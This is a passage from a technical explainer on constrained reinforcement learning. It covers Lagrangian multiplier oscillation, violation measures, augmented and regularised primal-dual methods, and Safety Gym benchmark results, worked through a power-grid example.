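| 2 | 0.4 | Always cautious (tie) | 0 | 0.3 |
| 3 | 0.3 | Always aggressive | 10 | 0.7 |
| 4 | 0.7 | Always cautious | 0 | 0.6 |
| 5 | 0.6 | Always cautious | 0 | 0.5 |
| 6 | 0.5 | Always cautious | 0 | 0.4 |
| 7 | 0.4 | Always cautious (tie) | 0 | 0.3 |

The price is 0.3 again at the start of iteration 8, so from iteration 3 onwards it repeats the cycle 0.3, 0.7, 0.6, 0.5, 0.4. Each cycle contains one aggressive policy and four cautious ones. After 1,000 iterations, 201 of the policies have been aggressive, and the average expected cost is 2.01.

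The average has to approach the limit. Adding up all the price updates gives

$$\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}\big(V_c(\pi_k)-d\big)\;\le\;\frac{\lambda_{K+1}}{\eta K}.$$

The price rises only when it is below 0.4, and each rise is 0.4, so it always stays below 0.8. The right-hand side therefore shrinks towards zero as $K$ grows. After 1,000 iterations it is $0.5/(0.05\times 1{,}000)=0.01$, which matches the excess found by counting.

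None of this constrains the last policy. An engineer who stops after iteration 1,000 deploys the always-cautious policy and gives up 0.8 in reward per night. Had the engineer stopped two iterations earlier, they would have deployed the always-aggressive policy, with 10 outage-hours every night, even though the average cost in the training log was about 2.01.

A smaller step size does not fix this. With η = 0.005, the Lagrange multiplier swings by 0.04 instead of 0.4, but the best policy is still one extreme when the multiplier is below 0.4 and the other when it is above. Averaging the multiplier does not work either. Over one cycle with η = 0.05, its average is 0.5, where the best policy is to always choose the cautious option.

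### Gradual updates also oscillate

In *Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs*, Lu, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested a primal-dual method that changes the policy gradually, without the abrupt jumps in step 1. They used a two-armed bandit, which is a repeated choice between two actions. The first arm earns a reward of 1. The second earns no reward but scores 1 on a separate measure, whose expected value must be at least 0.7. Equivalently, choosing the first arm has a cost of 1 and the expected cost can be at most 0.3, so the best policy chooses the first arm 30% of the time.

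The standard method kept oscillating around this policy during a run of 1,000 iterations because the Lagrange multiplier and the probability of choosing the first arm each control how fast the other changes. While the multiplier is too high, the probability keeps falling, and the multiplier starts to fall only after the probability has dropped below 30%. By the time the multiplier reaches the right value, the probability is well below its target, so the multiplier keeps falling and the probability starts to rise again. Practitioners can damp these oscillations with PID updates, which also respond to how fast the constraint violation changes. Lu and colleagues changed the objective instead, and their method settled down on the same bandit.

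### What a mixture policy guarantees

The classical guarantees for primal-dual methods avoid the problem by applying to a mixture policy, which draws uniformly from all the policies produced during training. The mixture's expected cost is the average of those policies' expected costs, so the inequality above becomes a guarantee about a policy one could, in principle, deploy. On the grid, the mixture of all 1,000 policies is aggressive on 20.1% of nights and earns 6.804 on average.

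The guarantee holds only on average over the random draw. Most draws produce a policy with no outages, but about one in five produces a policy with five times the permitted cost. If the operator redraws every night, the two kinds average out over the year. If the operator draws once and keeps that policy, the city has a 20.1% chance of 10 outage-hours every night from then on. The expected cost before the draw is 2.01 in both cases. Lu and colleagues consider this unacceptable for safety-critical applications because any single policy in the mixture may violate the limit badly.

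### Two ways to add up violations

An average over training policies can hide violations, just as an average over nights can. The *signed violation* is the sum of $V_c(\pi_k)-d$ over all episodes, so episodes below the limit cancel episodes above it. The *positive-part violation* is the sum of $\max(0,\;V_c(\pi_k)-d)$, which counts only the episodes above the limit. If $V_c(\pi_k)-d$ alternates between +3 and −3, then after 1,000 episodes the signed violation is zero and the positive-part violation is 1,500.

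Rewards have the same problem, because a policy that breaks the limit can earn more than the best permissible one. *Weak regret* adds up the signed differences from the best permissible policy, and *strong regret* adds up only the shortfalls. Researchers use the same two terms for the constraint, so a "weak" guarantee on violations allows cancellation.

The cycle on the power grid is perfect by the weak measures, which are signed sums. In every five iterations, the aggressive policy exceeds the limit by 8 and earns 3.2 more than the optimum of 6.8. The four cautious policies stay below the limit by a total of 8 and fall short of the optimum by a total of 3.2. Both signed sums therefore return to zero after each cycle, while the positive-part sums grow by 8 and 3.2 per cycle without end.

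The difference also affects what a theorem guarantees. Suppose a theorem limits the total violation over 10,000 episodes to $\sqrt{10{,}000}=100$. If the total counts only the positive part of each episode's violation, at most 33 episodes can use a policy that exceeds the limit by 3 or more. If the total is a signed sum, 5,000 episodes can use such a policy, provided that the other 5,000 fall far enough below the limit to compensate.

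Efroni and colleagues believed that their multiplier-based algorithms had weaker guarantees than those based on linear programming because of the optimisation method rather than a weakness in the proofs. In each episode, the linear program looks for the best policy that meets the estimated limit, and its solution may randomise. Any real violation comes from errors in the estimates, which shrink as data accumulate. Their dual algorithm works backwards from the last step and picks the best action in each state under the current multiplier, which produces a deterministic policy. On the power grid, it would keep jumping between the two extremes even with perfect estimates. Efroni and colleagues left open whether a multiplier-based method could do better.

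### Removing cancellation, at a price

Müller, Ramponi and colleagues (2023), in *Cancellation-Free Regret Bounds for Lagrangian Approaches in Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, gave a partial answer by changing step 1. Their method uses an *augmented Lagrangian*, in which the penalty curves upwards as the cost rises. In the notation used here, the policy update maximises

$$V_r(\pi)-\frac{1}{2\eta}\max\big(0,\;\lambda+\eta\,(V_c(\pi)-d)\big)^2 .$$

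In the power-grid example, an ordinary multiplier penalizes every outage-hour equally, so the best response is always an extreme. Under the augmented version, each additional outage-hour adds a larger penalty than the last, and the best policy is the one at which the next outage-hour would add exactly 0.4. With η = 0.05 and λ = 0, the first policy is still fully aggressive, and the multiplier rises to 0.4. At that value, the best choice is $p=0.2$, which uses exactly 2 outage-hours and leaves the multiplier unchanged. Training therefore reaches the right policy in its second iteration and stays there.

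This calculation assumes that the algorithm knows the rewards and costs. The algorithm of Müller and colleagues has to learn them, together with the transition probabilities. They prove that, with high probability, both the strong regret and the positive-part violation grow at most in proportion to $\sqrt K$, up to logarithmic factors. The proof requires a policy known to stay strictly inside every limit, and a lower bound on its slack. The algorithm first runs this policy for a fixed number of episodes to build a model of the environment. If the slack is small, halving it roughly quadruples the length of this phase. Müller and colleagues argue that requiring such a policy is often realistic. A racing team, for example, could start with a very slow car that never leaves the track.

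Computation is a bigger obstacle. Because of the curved penalty, the policy update is no longer an ordinary reinforcement learning problem, so the method approximates it by solving a series of ordinary ones. With the proof's step sizes and accuracies, the bound on the number of these problems grows with the fifth power of the episode number. Müller and colleagues acknowledge that their update takes more computation than the earlier dual algorithm's. Their result also covers only finite sets of states and actions.

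An alternative is to aim below the limit while the estimates are poor. *Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) gives two algorithms of this kind. The first also starts from a known safe policy. It adds a safety margin to each action's estimated cost and shrinks that margin as the agent gains experience with the action. The agent follows the safe policy until that policy's estimated cost, including margins, falls below the midpoint between its true cost and the limit. From then on, the agent chooses among all policies whose estimated cost, including margins, meets the limit.

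Suppose the controller estimates that an aggressive night causes 10 outage-hours, with a margin of 6, and that the margin for a cautious night is negligible. It would then assume an aggressive night causes 16 outage-hours and choose it with probability at most $2/16$, or 12.5%. As the margin shrinks, this maximum rises towards 20%. Liu and colleagues prove that, with high probability, no policy used during learning exceeds the limit in expectation. Reward regret still grows only as $\sqrt K$, but the bound is inversely proportional to the safe policy's slack, so learning is slow when the safe policy barely meets the limit.

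The second algorithm is a primal-dual method for cases where no safe policy is known, but the designer knows a cost below the limit that some policy achieves. It replaces the limit $d$ with $d-\epsilon_k$ in the multiplier update, where $\epsilon_k$ shrinks roughly as $1/\sqrt k$. The tightening adds up to an amount proportional to $\sqrt K$, enough to offset the growth in violations from estimation errors and the multiplier. The total violation therefore stays below a constant however long learning lasts.

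This "bounded violation" is weaker than it sounds, because Liu and colleagues apply the bound to the signed sum. If the city tightened its limit from 2 to 1.5, a cycling controller would use the always-aggressive policy 15% of the time instead of 20%, and each use would still cost 10. The constant can also be very large. The tightened problem may have no solution until $\epsilon_k$ is small enough, and the formula for the number of episodes this takes contains the factor $H^4S^3A$ divided by the square of the slack, where $S$ is the number of states and $A$ the number of actions. For 10 steps, 10 states, 2 actions and a slack of 1, that factor alone is 20 million.

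### Giving each price a single best policy

Step 1 produces extremes because several policies tie at the right price and a tiny change in price breaks the tie. *Entropy regularisation* removes ties by paying the agent a small bonus for randomness. In each state, the bonus is

$$\tau\,\Big(-\sum_a \pi(a\mid s)\ln\pi(a\mid s)\Big),$$

where τ sets its size. Every price then has exactly one best policy, and this policy changes smoothly with the price. On the power grid, the probability of the aggressive plan becomes

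$$p(\lambda)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(4-10\lambda)/\tau}} .$$

With τ = 1 and the same step of 0.05, the first five policies choose the aggressive option with probabilities of 98%, 52%, 18%, 19.5% and 19.9%. The last iterate is now the right policy, and the Lagrange multiplier settles at about 0.54. This is above the 0.4 found earlier because the multiplier also has to offset the bonus for mixing.

A larger bonus allows bigger price steps but distorts the policy. With τ = 0.1, the price settles only if the step is below 0.0125, and a step of 0.05 overshoots and brings the oscillation back. The distortion happens to be zero on the grid, where only one value of $p$ meets the limit exactly. In larger problems, the agent also randomises where the limit does not require it, which can reduce the reward by an amount proportional to τ.

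Lu and colleagues add a second correction, *dual regularisation*, which pulls the multiplier slightly towards zero at every update:

$$\lambda_{k+1}=\max\big(0,\;(1-\eta\mu)\lambda_k+\eta\,(V_c(\pi_k)-d)\big).$$

The pull makes the effect of old errors fade instead of accumulating. Since the price also moves only a little each time, the previous policy is already close to the best one for the new price. One policy update per price is then enough to stay close, which avoids a computationally intensive search for the best policy at each price.

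Dual regularisation leaves the cost slightly above the limit, because the multiplier settles where $V_c-d=\mu\lambda$. In the bandit experiment, Lu and colleagues set τ = μ = 0.01, and the multiplier settles near 1. The second arm therefore gets about 69% of the choices instead of the required 70%. A designer could compensate by tightening the limit by the same amount.

Lu and colleagues count the policy-gradient evaluations needed to reach an error of ε. At that error, the last iterate earns within about ε of the best permissible reward and exceeds each limit by at most about ε. They compare their results with a dozen earlier ones. Three of these show the range: *A Dual Approach to Constrained Markov Decision Processes with Entropy Regularization* (2022), *Last-Iterate Convergent Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Constrained MDPs* (2023) and *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained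 MDPs* (2024). The table follows their comparison and leaves out constants and logarithmic factors.

| Result | Evaluations | Must every state be a possible start? | Other conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| *A Dual Approach* | $1/\epsilon^2$ | Yes | Solves the priced problem accurately at each price |
| *Last-Iterate Convergent Policy Gradient* | $1/\epsilon^6$ | Yes | One limit only; restricts the allowed action probabilities |
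| *Truly No-Regret Learning* | $1/\epsilon^{10}$ | No | Episodes of fixed length |
| Lu and colleagues, dual descent | $1/\epsilon^2$ | No | Solves the priced problem accurately at each price |
| Lu and colleagues, one policy update per price | $1/\epsilon^5$ | No | None beyond those below |
| Lu and colleagues, one update and a good first policy | $1/\epsilon^{3.5}$ | No | First policy close to the best one for the first price |

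The requirement in the third column is restrictive. A delivery robot, for instance, starts its day at the depot, not at a random point in the city. Reducing the error tenfold multiplies the work by 100 at the rate $1/\epsilon^2$, by about 3,200 at $1/\epsilon^{3.5}$ and by 10 billion at $1/\epsilon^{10}$. With a good first policy, making $n$ policy updates per price gives an exponent of $2+3/2^n$, so three updates bring it down to about 2.4. A few earlier results have much faster, logarithmic rates, but according to Lu and colleagues they apply to a single limit, depend on constants that may be unbounded, or hold only when ε is already very small.

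All three new results assume that the numbers of states and actions are finite, that some policy stays strictly inside every limit, and that each policy's value is known exactly. They therefore measure how much computation is needed rather than how much experience, although an appendix allows for errors in the estimated values. Lu and colleagues also extend the $1/\epsilon^{3.5}$ rate to policies built from linear features, provided the features can represent the relevant values with an error of order $\epsilon^4$.

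The researchers tested the method on two small grid puzzles, with 21 and 25 states, where it approached the optimum faster than five alternatives and did not oscillate. They tuned every method and reported its best setting among those whose final policy violated the limit by at most 0.001, so the comparison does not show how often an untuned run would end badly. They leave large control tasks to future work.

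### A price without memory

An ordinary multiplier is a record of past violations, which allows slack in one episode to offset a violation in another. *Cancellation-Free Constrained SquareCB for Safe Controller Selection* (Pandit, Ganguly and Ghosh, 2026) does not keep this record. It studies *contextual bandits*, in which the learner sees some information at the start of each round, chooses one action, and observes only that action's reward and cost. The choice does not affect later rounds. In the paper's example, a supervisor looks at a drone's payload or a building's weather forecast and then picks one of several ready-made controllers for the next episode.

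The learner predicts the performance and cost of each controller from past data, and assigns lower probability to controllers that look worse. In each round, it searches for the smallest price at which the predicted cost of its policy is within the budget. If the predicted cost jumps past the budget at some price, the learner mixes the policies on the two sides of the jump so that the predicted cost equals the budget. With accurate predictions and almost no exploration, it would find a price of 0.4 on the power grid and mix the two plans at 20%, which is the biased coin of Beutler and Ross. Since the price depends only on current predictions, staying under the budget in one round does not let the learner exceed it in a later one.

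Pandit and colleagues prove bounds on the positive-part violation and the strong regret. With a finite set of candidate prediction models, both bounds grow roughly as $\sqrt T$ over $T$ rounds. The regret bound gets worse as the slack of the safest policy shrinks, but the violation bound does not. The proof uses the fact that a policy can beat the best permissible one only by exceeding the limit, and by at most $\lambda^*$ per unit of excess. On the power grid, the always-aggressive policy reaches this maximum, since it exceeds the limit by 8 and earns $0.4\times 8=3.2$ more than the best permissible policy.

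In simulations of a quadrotor and a heated building, constraint violation was 6 to 9 times lower than with methods whose penalty weight depends on past violations, and regret was lower or comparable. The result requires the true reward and cost functions to be among the candidate models. The setting also leaves out the hardest part of a CMDP, because today's choice of controller does not change tomorrow's situation.

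### Expected cost again

In the basic version, the budget applies to an average over contexts, so the learner could exceed it on windy days and stay below it on calm ones. Pandit and colleagues also give a version with the same rates that applies the budget in every context. Even then, the cost is an average over the random choice of controller and whatever else varies in the episode.

The other strong guarantees have the same limitation because they compute violations from the expected cost $V_c(\pi_k)$. A controller that used the 20% mix from the first night would have an expected cost of 2 every night and therefore zero positive-part violation, yet one night in five would still have 10 outage-hours. If the cycling controller used each of its policies for one night, it would have the same share of bad nights, but its positive-part violation would grow by 8 every five nights. Positive-part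 violation therefore measures whether the learner holds a permissible policy, which matters a great deal when training stops, but it does not count bad nights.

To count them, one would replace $V_c(\pi_k)$ in the sum with the cost that actually occurred. Pandit and colleagues mention the related option of clipping each cost at the budget before averaging, so that only the excess counts. They point out that this is a different and more pessimistic constraint. On the power grid, the expected excess is $8p$, and requiring it to be zero would rule out the aggressive plan.

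## Robot navigation tests: how learned multipliers behave in practice

Since 2019, the usual test of constrained methods has been a simulated robot that tries to reach goals while keeping its contact with hazards under a limit. Most convergence results for multiplier methods don't cover this case, because they assume a short list of states and exactly known values. The robot has too many states to list, a neural network chooses its movements, and the algorithm has to estimate the expected contact with hazards from a limited number of noisy episodes.

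### Why robots among hazards became the standard test

OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019), the post that announced the first of these test suites, explains the idea with a self-driving car that earns money for every trip and pays a fine for every collision. If the designer fixes the fine in advance and trips pay well enough, reckless driving can be worthwhile. In the constrained version, the designer chooses an acceptable collision rate, and training adjusts the fine until the car meets it. In the accompanying paper, *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Ray, Achiam and Amodei add that a designer cannot work out the right fine from the desired level of safety before running the algorithm. If the fine is too small, the agent learns unsafe behaviour, and if it is too large, the agent may learn nothing.

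When Safety Gym was released in 2019, papers used different environments and measures, which made their methods hard to compare. Safety Gym supplied 18 environments with hazards, one for each combination of three robots, three tasks and two obstacle densities. The layout changes at random in every episode, so an agent cannot succeed by memorising a route. The survey *Trustworthy Reinforcement Learning Against Intrinsic Vulnerabilities* (2022) described it as one of the most popular public benchmarks in the field. Ji, Zhang and colleagues introduced its successor, *Safety-Gymnasium*, in 2023. Recent studies also use the successor's locomotion tasks, in which a robot must run as fast as it can under a speed limit.

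### One unit of cost

In Safety Gym, every time step with an unsafe interaction adds 1 to the cost. Depending on the task, unsafe interactions include entering a marked circle on the floor, knocking a fragile vase, touching a moving object or pressing the wrong button. In the experiments of Ray and colleagues, two such events in the same step count as 1. A limit of 25 therefore allows an average of 25 unsafe steps per episode.

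The marked circles do not physically obstruct the robot, so the quickest way to a goal often leads through them. The cost per step inside a circle is also the same at any speed. A robot that crosses twice as fast spends half as many steps inside and incurs half the cost, although with a real hazard the faster crossing might well do more damage. The easier version of the goal task also includes one vase, and the benchmark deliberately assigns no cost to hitting it.

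Ray and colleagues discuss the objection that a designer can get a cost function wrong just as easily as a reward function, so constraints only move the problem of specifying good behaviour. They answer that separating what the agent should do from what it must not do makes safety requirements easier to learn and reuse. A cost for striking a person, for example, applies whatever the robot is building. This is a good argument for reusing a cost that someone has already written, but it does not help with the vase, because nobody wrote a cost for it.

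A recommended measure of safety during training is the *cost rate*, which is the total cost divided by the number of steps. Unlike the positive-part violation, it counts unsafe steps in episodes whose total cost stays below the limit, because those steps are harmful too. However, a run with large swings in cost can have the same rate as a steady one.

### Three ways to set the penalty

The standard baseline is *PPO-Lagrangian*. It combines a Lagrange multiplier with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a widely used algorithm that discourages large changes to the policy in a single update. After each round of policy updates, it changes the multiplier by η times the excess cost $\xi_k=V_c(\pi_k)-d$, as on the power grid. This *gradient update* tends to oscillate, so Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel proposed a replacement in 2020, borrowed from the proportional-integral-derivative (PID) controllers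 that engineers use in thermostats and motors:

$$\lambda_{k+1}=\max\big(0,\;K_P\,\xi_k+K_I\,I_k+K_D\,\Delta_k\big).$$

The integral $I_k=\max(0,\,I_{k-1}+\xi_k)$ accumulates past excess, and $\Delta_k=\max(0,\,V_c(\pi_k)-V_c(\pi_{k-1}))$ measures how much the cost has just risen. The constants $K_P$, $K_I$ and $K_D$ weight the terms. With only the integral term, the formula is the ordinary gradient update.

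Suppose the limit is 25 and the cost falls from 45 to 35 to 25 over three updates, starting from $I=0$. The integral goes from 20 to 30 and stays at 30, so the ordinary multiplier is at its highest when the cost reaches the limit, and it keeps pushing the cost down. With $K_P=K_I=K$, the PID multiplier is $40K$, $40K$ and then $30K$, so it has already started to fall by then. The derivative term, which acts when the cost rises even if it is still below the limit, is zero in this example.

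*Constrained policy optimisation* (CPO) does without a stored multiplier. At each update it solves a small optimisation problem over the policy's parameters θ:

$$\max_\theta\; g^\top(\theta-\theta_k)\quad\text{subject to}\quad V_c(\pi_k)-d+b^\top(\theta-\theta_k)\le 0,\quad \tfrac12(\theta-\theta_k)^\top H(\theta-\theta_k)\le\delta .$$

The vectors $g$ and $b$ are the gradients of the expected reward and expected cost. The last condition defines a *trust region*, the set of policies close enough to the current one for these straight-line approximations to be reasonable. CPO calculates a new penalty at every step from current estimates. On the power grid, where the expected cost is exactly linear in $p$, CPO would raise $p$ in small steps and stop at 0.2.

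Neural network policies are not linear, and CPO did poorly in the first Safety Gym tests. Ray and colleagues averaged the results over all 18 environments, with three runs in each, and scaled them so that unconstrained PPO scored 1. PPO-Lagrangian had 24% of PPO's reward and 2.6% of its excess cost. CPO had 78% of the reward but 59% of the excess cost. According to OpenAI, this overturned an earlier finding in CPO's favour. These scores are for 2019 implementations, but multiplier methods are still the usual baseline.

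### A test with 2,480 training runs

*Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues, 2025, revised March 2026) compares the automatic updates with a well-chosen fixed multiplier on eight Safety-Gymnasium tasks. In four of them, a simple robot called Point, which can turn and move forwards or backwards on a flat plane, navigates among hazards. In the other four, simulated jointed bodies run under a speed limit.

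They first trained PPO on each of the eight tasks with 25 fixed multipliers between 0.1 and 10, using ten random seeds per setting. They plotted return (total reward per episode) against cost to estimate how much reward each level of cost allows. They then chose two limits per task and trained three versions at each limit. One used the fixed multiplier at which the measured cost curve crossed the limit, one used the gradient update, and one used the PID update. The $8\times(25+3\times 2)\times 10=2{,}480$ runs lasted 35 million steps each and took about 57,000 hours of processor time in total.

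Spoor and colleagues rescaled the gradients so that reward and cost affect the policy equally when λ = 1, whatever the task. The multipliers in these runs therefore don't measure how much a unit of cost is worth in the original units of reward. The best fixed value still ranged from 0.07 for Hopper at a limit of 400 to 7.95 for the button task at a limit of 10. On PointGoal1, the easier goal task for the Point robot, it was 4.67 at a limit of 10 and 2.31 at a limit of 25.

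The table gives return and then cost for half of the tasks, averaged over the last 5% of training and over ten seeds.

| Task | Limit | Fixed multiplier | Gradient update | PID update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal1 | 10 | 5.8 / 8.49 | 6.6 / 9.06 | 22.3 / 27.47 |
| PointGoal1 | 25 | 23.8 / 25.48 | 22.8 / 25.52 | 24.7 / 30.84 |
| PointButton1 | 10 | 0.3 / 11.39 | 0.5 / 7.78 | 3.8 / 15.56 |
| PointButton1 | 25 | 3.8 / 14.11 | 5.6 / 26.73 | 5.4 / 24.85 |
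| Hopper | 25 | 1,292 / 6.3 | 1,683 / 24.5 | 1,444 / 26.6 |
| Hopper | 400 | 1,980 / 428.9 | 1,683 / 357.8 | 1,713 / 347.5 |
| Ant | 25 | −2,602 / 0.5 | 3,387 / 27.8 | 3,332 / 18.6 |
| Ant | 400 | 4,023 / 506.3 | 2,727 / 323.5 | 2,204 / 376.7 |

On PointGoal1, with a limit of 10 unsafe steps per episode, the PID runs achieved more than three times the return of the gradient runs, but only because they averaged 27.47 unsafe steps, nearly three times the limit. The gradient runs averaged 9.06. A comparison of returns alone would therefore favor PID even though it violated the limit.

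The PID runs may have overshot the limit because their multiplier was slow to respond. Spoor and colleagues tested only one PID setting, $K_P=K_I=0.0001$ and $K_D=0$, which they describe as the most common in practice. The gradient update used a step size of 0.035, or 350 times $K_I$, so an excess of 17 adds about 0.6 to the gradient multiplier at each update but only 0.0017 to the accumulating part of the PID multiplier. A larger $K_I$ might have closed much of the gap, so these results do not show that PID control is worse.

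### Finishing near the limit

Across the eight tasks and two limits, the average cost of the gradient runs was within 10% of the limit in 8 of 16 cases and within 23% in all 16. It slightly exceeded the limit in four cases. On PointGoal1 with a limit of 25, the average was 25.52, with a standard deviation of 0.56 across seeds.

Under this objective, the best policy usually uses the full cost limit because reward and cost conflict in these tasks. A policy below the limit can usually get more reward by taking a shorter route through a hazard. On PointGoal1, raising the limit from 10 to 25 increased the gradient runs' return from 6.6 to 22.8, or about one unit of return for each extra unsafe step. An agent that stopped at 15 unsafe steps under a limit of 25 would give up reward that the designer had allowed.

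Ray and colleagues justify a threshold by saying that a safety requirement usually has a saturation point, below which further reductions make no useful difference. If the limit is set at that point, using all of it does no harm. Such a point probably exists for the temperature of a motor. It is harder to see why the 25th contact with a hazard would be harmless when the 26th is not. Spoor and colleagues remark that people often set the limit to an arbitrary value.

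The Hopper results show that an agent may incur more cost when the limit allows it, even if its return doesn't improve. When the limit rose from 25 to 400, the gradient runs' cost rose from 24.5 to 357.8, while their return stayed at 1,683. With so much slack, the multiplier did little to keep the cost down. A designer who wanted the lowest cost among equally good policies would have to specify that separately, for example by adding a small permanent penalty on the cost.

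An average near the limit can also hide large differences between runs. With a limit of 400, the fixed multiplier for HalfCheetah gave an average cost of 284 over ten runs, with a standard deviation of 428. Because costs cannot be negative, a spread that wide means at least one run was well over 400 while others were far below the average. Spoor and colleagues ask whether practitioners should train with a stricter limit than they need, so that an individual run is more likely to comply.

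### The choice of limit changes the winner

The usual rule for ranking methods, which Ray and colleagues recommend, places every agent that meets the limit above every agent that does not. If compliant agents are then ranked by return, the gradient update wins on five of the eight tasks at the lower limit. At the higher limit, PID wins on four, the gradient update on two and the fixed multiplier on one. No method wins on PointGoal1, where all three exceed the limit of 25. Only Walker2d has the same winner at both limits.

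Part of this comes from the rule, which disqualifies a method for exceeding the limit by 2%. The rest depends on how much return increases with each extra unit of cost. In the circle task, return rises steeply with cost up to about 20 and then levels off, so tightening the limit from 150 to 100 would make little difference, but tightening it from 20 to 10 could reduce return a lot. In the button task, the relationship is nearly linear. Spoor and colleagues therefore recommend testing at several limits from both the steep and flat parts of each curve, such as 15 and 40 for PointGoal1.

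For Hopper, the curve is steep below a cost of 25, flat up to about 300 and then steep again. The true curve of best possible reward against limit is concave, as shown in the proof of the zero duality gap, so it cannot steepen again after flattening. A looser limit also cannot reduce the best possible reward, yet on Ant both automatic methods earned less at 400 than at 25. These curves therefore reflect what PPO learned in 35 million steps, not the best possible reward. In preliminary tests on the circle task, another learning algorithm, soft actor-critic (SAC), produced a different curve and a less favourable trade-off.

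### Letting the limit move

If nobody knows the right limit in advance, training can search for one. Ding, Huan and Ribeiro (2023), in *Resilient Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, let the algorithm relax a limit at a price. In the notation used so far, their problem is

$$\max_{\pi,\,x}\; V_r(\pi)-h(x)\quad\text{subject to}\quad V_c(\pi)\le d+x ,$$

where $x$ is the amount of relaxation and $h$ is a penalty that the designer chooses, such as $\alpha x^2$. At the solution, the penalty for relaxing the limit slightly further equals the reward gained by doing so, which is the optimal multiplier. When the multiplier is a single number at the chosen limit, the condition is $h'(x)=\lambda^*$.

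On the power grid, $\lambda^*=0.4$ for any limit below 10. With α = 0.1, the condition $0.2x=0.4$ gives $x=2$, so the limit rises from 2 outage-hours to 4. The reward rises from 6.8 to 7.6, and the penalty offsets 0.4 of that gain. With α = 1, the limit rises only to 2.2.

The method is most useful when the original limits are impossible to meet. An ordinary multiplier then keeps growing, and the reward has less and less influence on the policy. Ding and colleagues tested this on a larger version of the monitoring problem. The robot was supposed to meet requirements for two areas and spend its remaining time in a third, but the two requirements could not both be met. The ordinary method produced a policy that never monitored the third area. The resilient method relaxed the requirements, and its policy divided the robot's time among all three. Ding and colleagues did not use Safety-Gymnasium,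 so it is unclear how well the method works with noisy estimates and large networks.

The designer still has to choose $h$, and α = 0.1 is no easier to justify than a limit of 4. Letting reward loosen a safety limit is also risky, because the limit loosens most where breaking it increases reward the most. That may be acceptable for a delivery target, but not for a limit on how often a robot hits people.

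### Keeping track of the remaining budget

All the methods so far limit the average cost over episodes. To limit the cost of each episode, the agent needs its remaining budget as an input. *Saute RL* adds this budget to the state and replaces the reward with a large penalty once the budget runs out.

Suppose the night on the power grid lasts ten hours and the controller can change plans every hour. Each hour, the aggressive plan earns 1 and causes one outage-hour, while the cautious plan earns 0.6 and causes none. A controller that tracks its running total of outage-hours can be aggressive for two hours and cautious for the other eight. It earns $2+4.8=6.8$ every night, the same as the average from using the aggressive plan on 20% of nights, and never exceeds 2 outage-hours. If outages happened at fixed times, a clock would be enough, but if they were random, the controller would need the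 running total.

Jiang, Mai and colleagues (2023), in *Solving Richly Constrained Reinforcement Learning through State Augmentation and Reward Penalties*, use a closely related method. They add the cost so far to the state and charge only the episodes that go over the limit:

$$\max_\pi\;\mathbb{E}_\pi[R]-\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_\pi\big[C\cdot\mathbb{1}(C>d)\big].$$

Here $R$ and $C$ are the total reward and cost of an episode, and the indicator $\mathbb{1}(C>d)$ is 1 when the episode exceeds the limit and 0 otherwise. Low cost in one episode therefore cannot offset a violation in another. On the ten-hour grid, any λ above 0.32 makes two aggressive hours the best choice. In general, as λ grows without bound, the best policy never exceeds the limit, provided that some policy can always stay within it.

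Changing the charge changes what the method controls. A flat charge for every episode over the limit controls the probability of exceeding it. A charge proportional to the excess controls the average excess, $\mathbb{E}[\max(C-d,0)]$. Jiang and colleagues call the second a CVaR constraint, although CVaR normally means the average cost of the worst episodes. The two are related, because setting $z=d$ in the CVaR formula gives

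$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\tau(C)\le d+\tfrac1\tau\,\mathbb{E}_\pi\big[\max(C-d,0)\big].$$

If the average excess is 0.1, for example, the worst 10% of episodes cost at most $d+1$ on average.

The drawback is that the designer chooses λ and must accept whatever probability or average excess results. This brings back the fixed fine that constrained learning was supposed to replace. Jiang and colleagues prove that a large enough λ guarantees any chosen probability, but the bound can be much larger than necessary. To keep at most 5% of nights above the limit on the original power grid, it requires $\lambda\ge(10-6)/(0.05\times 2)=40$, although any value above 0.4 already rules out the aggressive plan. In practice, their algorithm lowers λ by 5% whenever the cost of every recent episode stayed below the limit, until λ reaches a set minimum.

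Their 2023 tests were small. In an 8-by-8 grid with pits, an agent had to reach a goal with an average cost of at most 2, which left room for one pit. Both versions of their method met the limit after about 1,000 episodes. A rival method based on Lyapunov functions earned more reward, but its final cost was more than twice the limit. In a second test, with cars merging on a motorway under a tail constraint, their method did marginally better than worst-case soft actor-critic, then a leading algorithm for tail risk. That algorithm estimates the spread of future costs as well as their average. Each result is an average over only five runs, and the grid test measured average cost, so it gives little evidence of how reliably the method limits cost in individual episodes.

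### A multiplier for every state

A single multiplier charges the same price for risk everywhere. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning*, argue that this makes a robot too cautious in open space and not cautious enough beside a hazard. They want to limit the future cost from each state separately:

$$F^\pi(s)=\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t\ge 0}\gamma^t c(s_t)\,\Big|\,s_0=s\Big]\le d\quad\text{for every relevant } s .$$

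A continuous space has infinitely many states, so a second neural network learns a multiplier $\lambda(s)$ as a function of the state. Earlier networks of this kind were unstable. Raising the multiplier at the edge of a hazard also raises it in safe places nearby, because a network generalises from one state to similar ones. Once the robot stops visiting a dangerous place, the network can also lose the high multiplier it had learned there.

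Zhang and colleagues make two changes. The first is an augmented Lagrangian, whose penalty responds to a violation immediately without waiting for the multiplier to catch up. The second changes how the multiplier network learns. Earlier methods pushed its weights in the direction of the current violation, which can change the multipliers themselves by unpredictable amounts. The new method calculates a target for each sampled state,

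$$\lambda_{\text{target}}(s)=\max\big(0,\;\lambda(s)+\rho F^\pi(s)\big),$$

and trains the network to match it, as in ordinary supervised learning. This target is for a limit of zero. The factor ρ increases by 1% at a time while violations remain large, up to a maximum of 5.

The proof that the multipliers converge assumes that the reward is concave and the cost convex in the policy, and that the networks can represent the required functions exactly. The assumption about reward and cost generally fails in a CMDP. Using occupancy measures avoids this problem for a single limit on an average, but Zhang and colleagues say that this approach is difficult to extend to a limit at every state. The evidence for the method is therefore mostly experimental.

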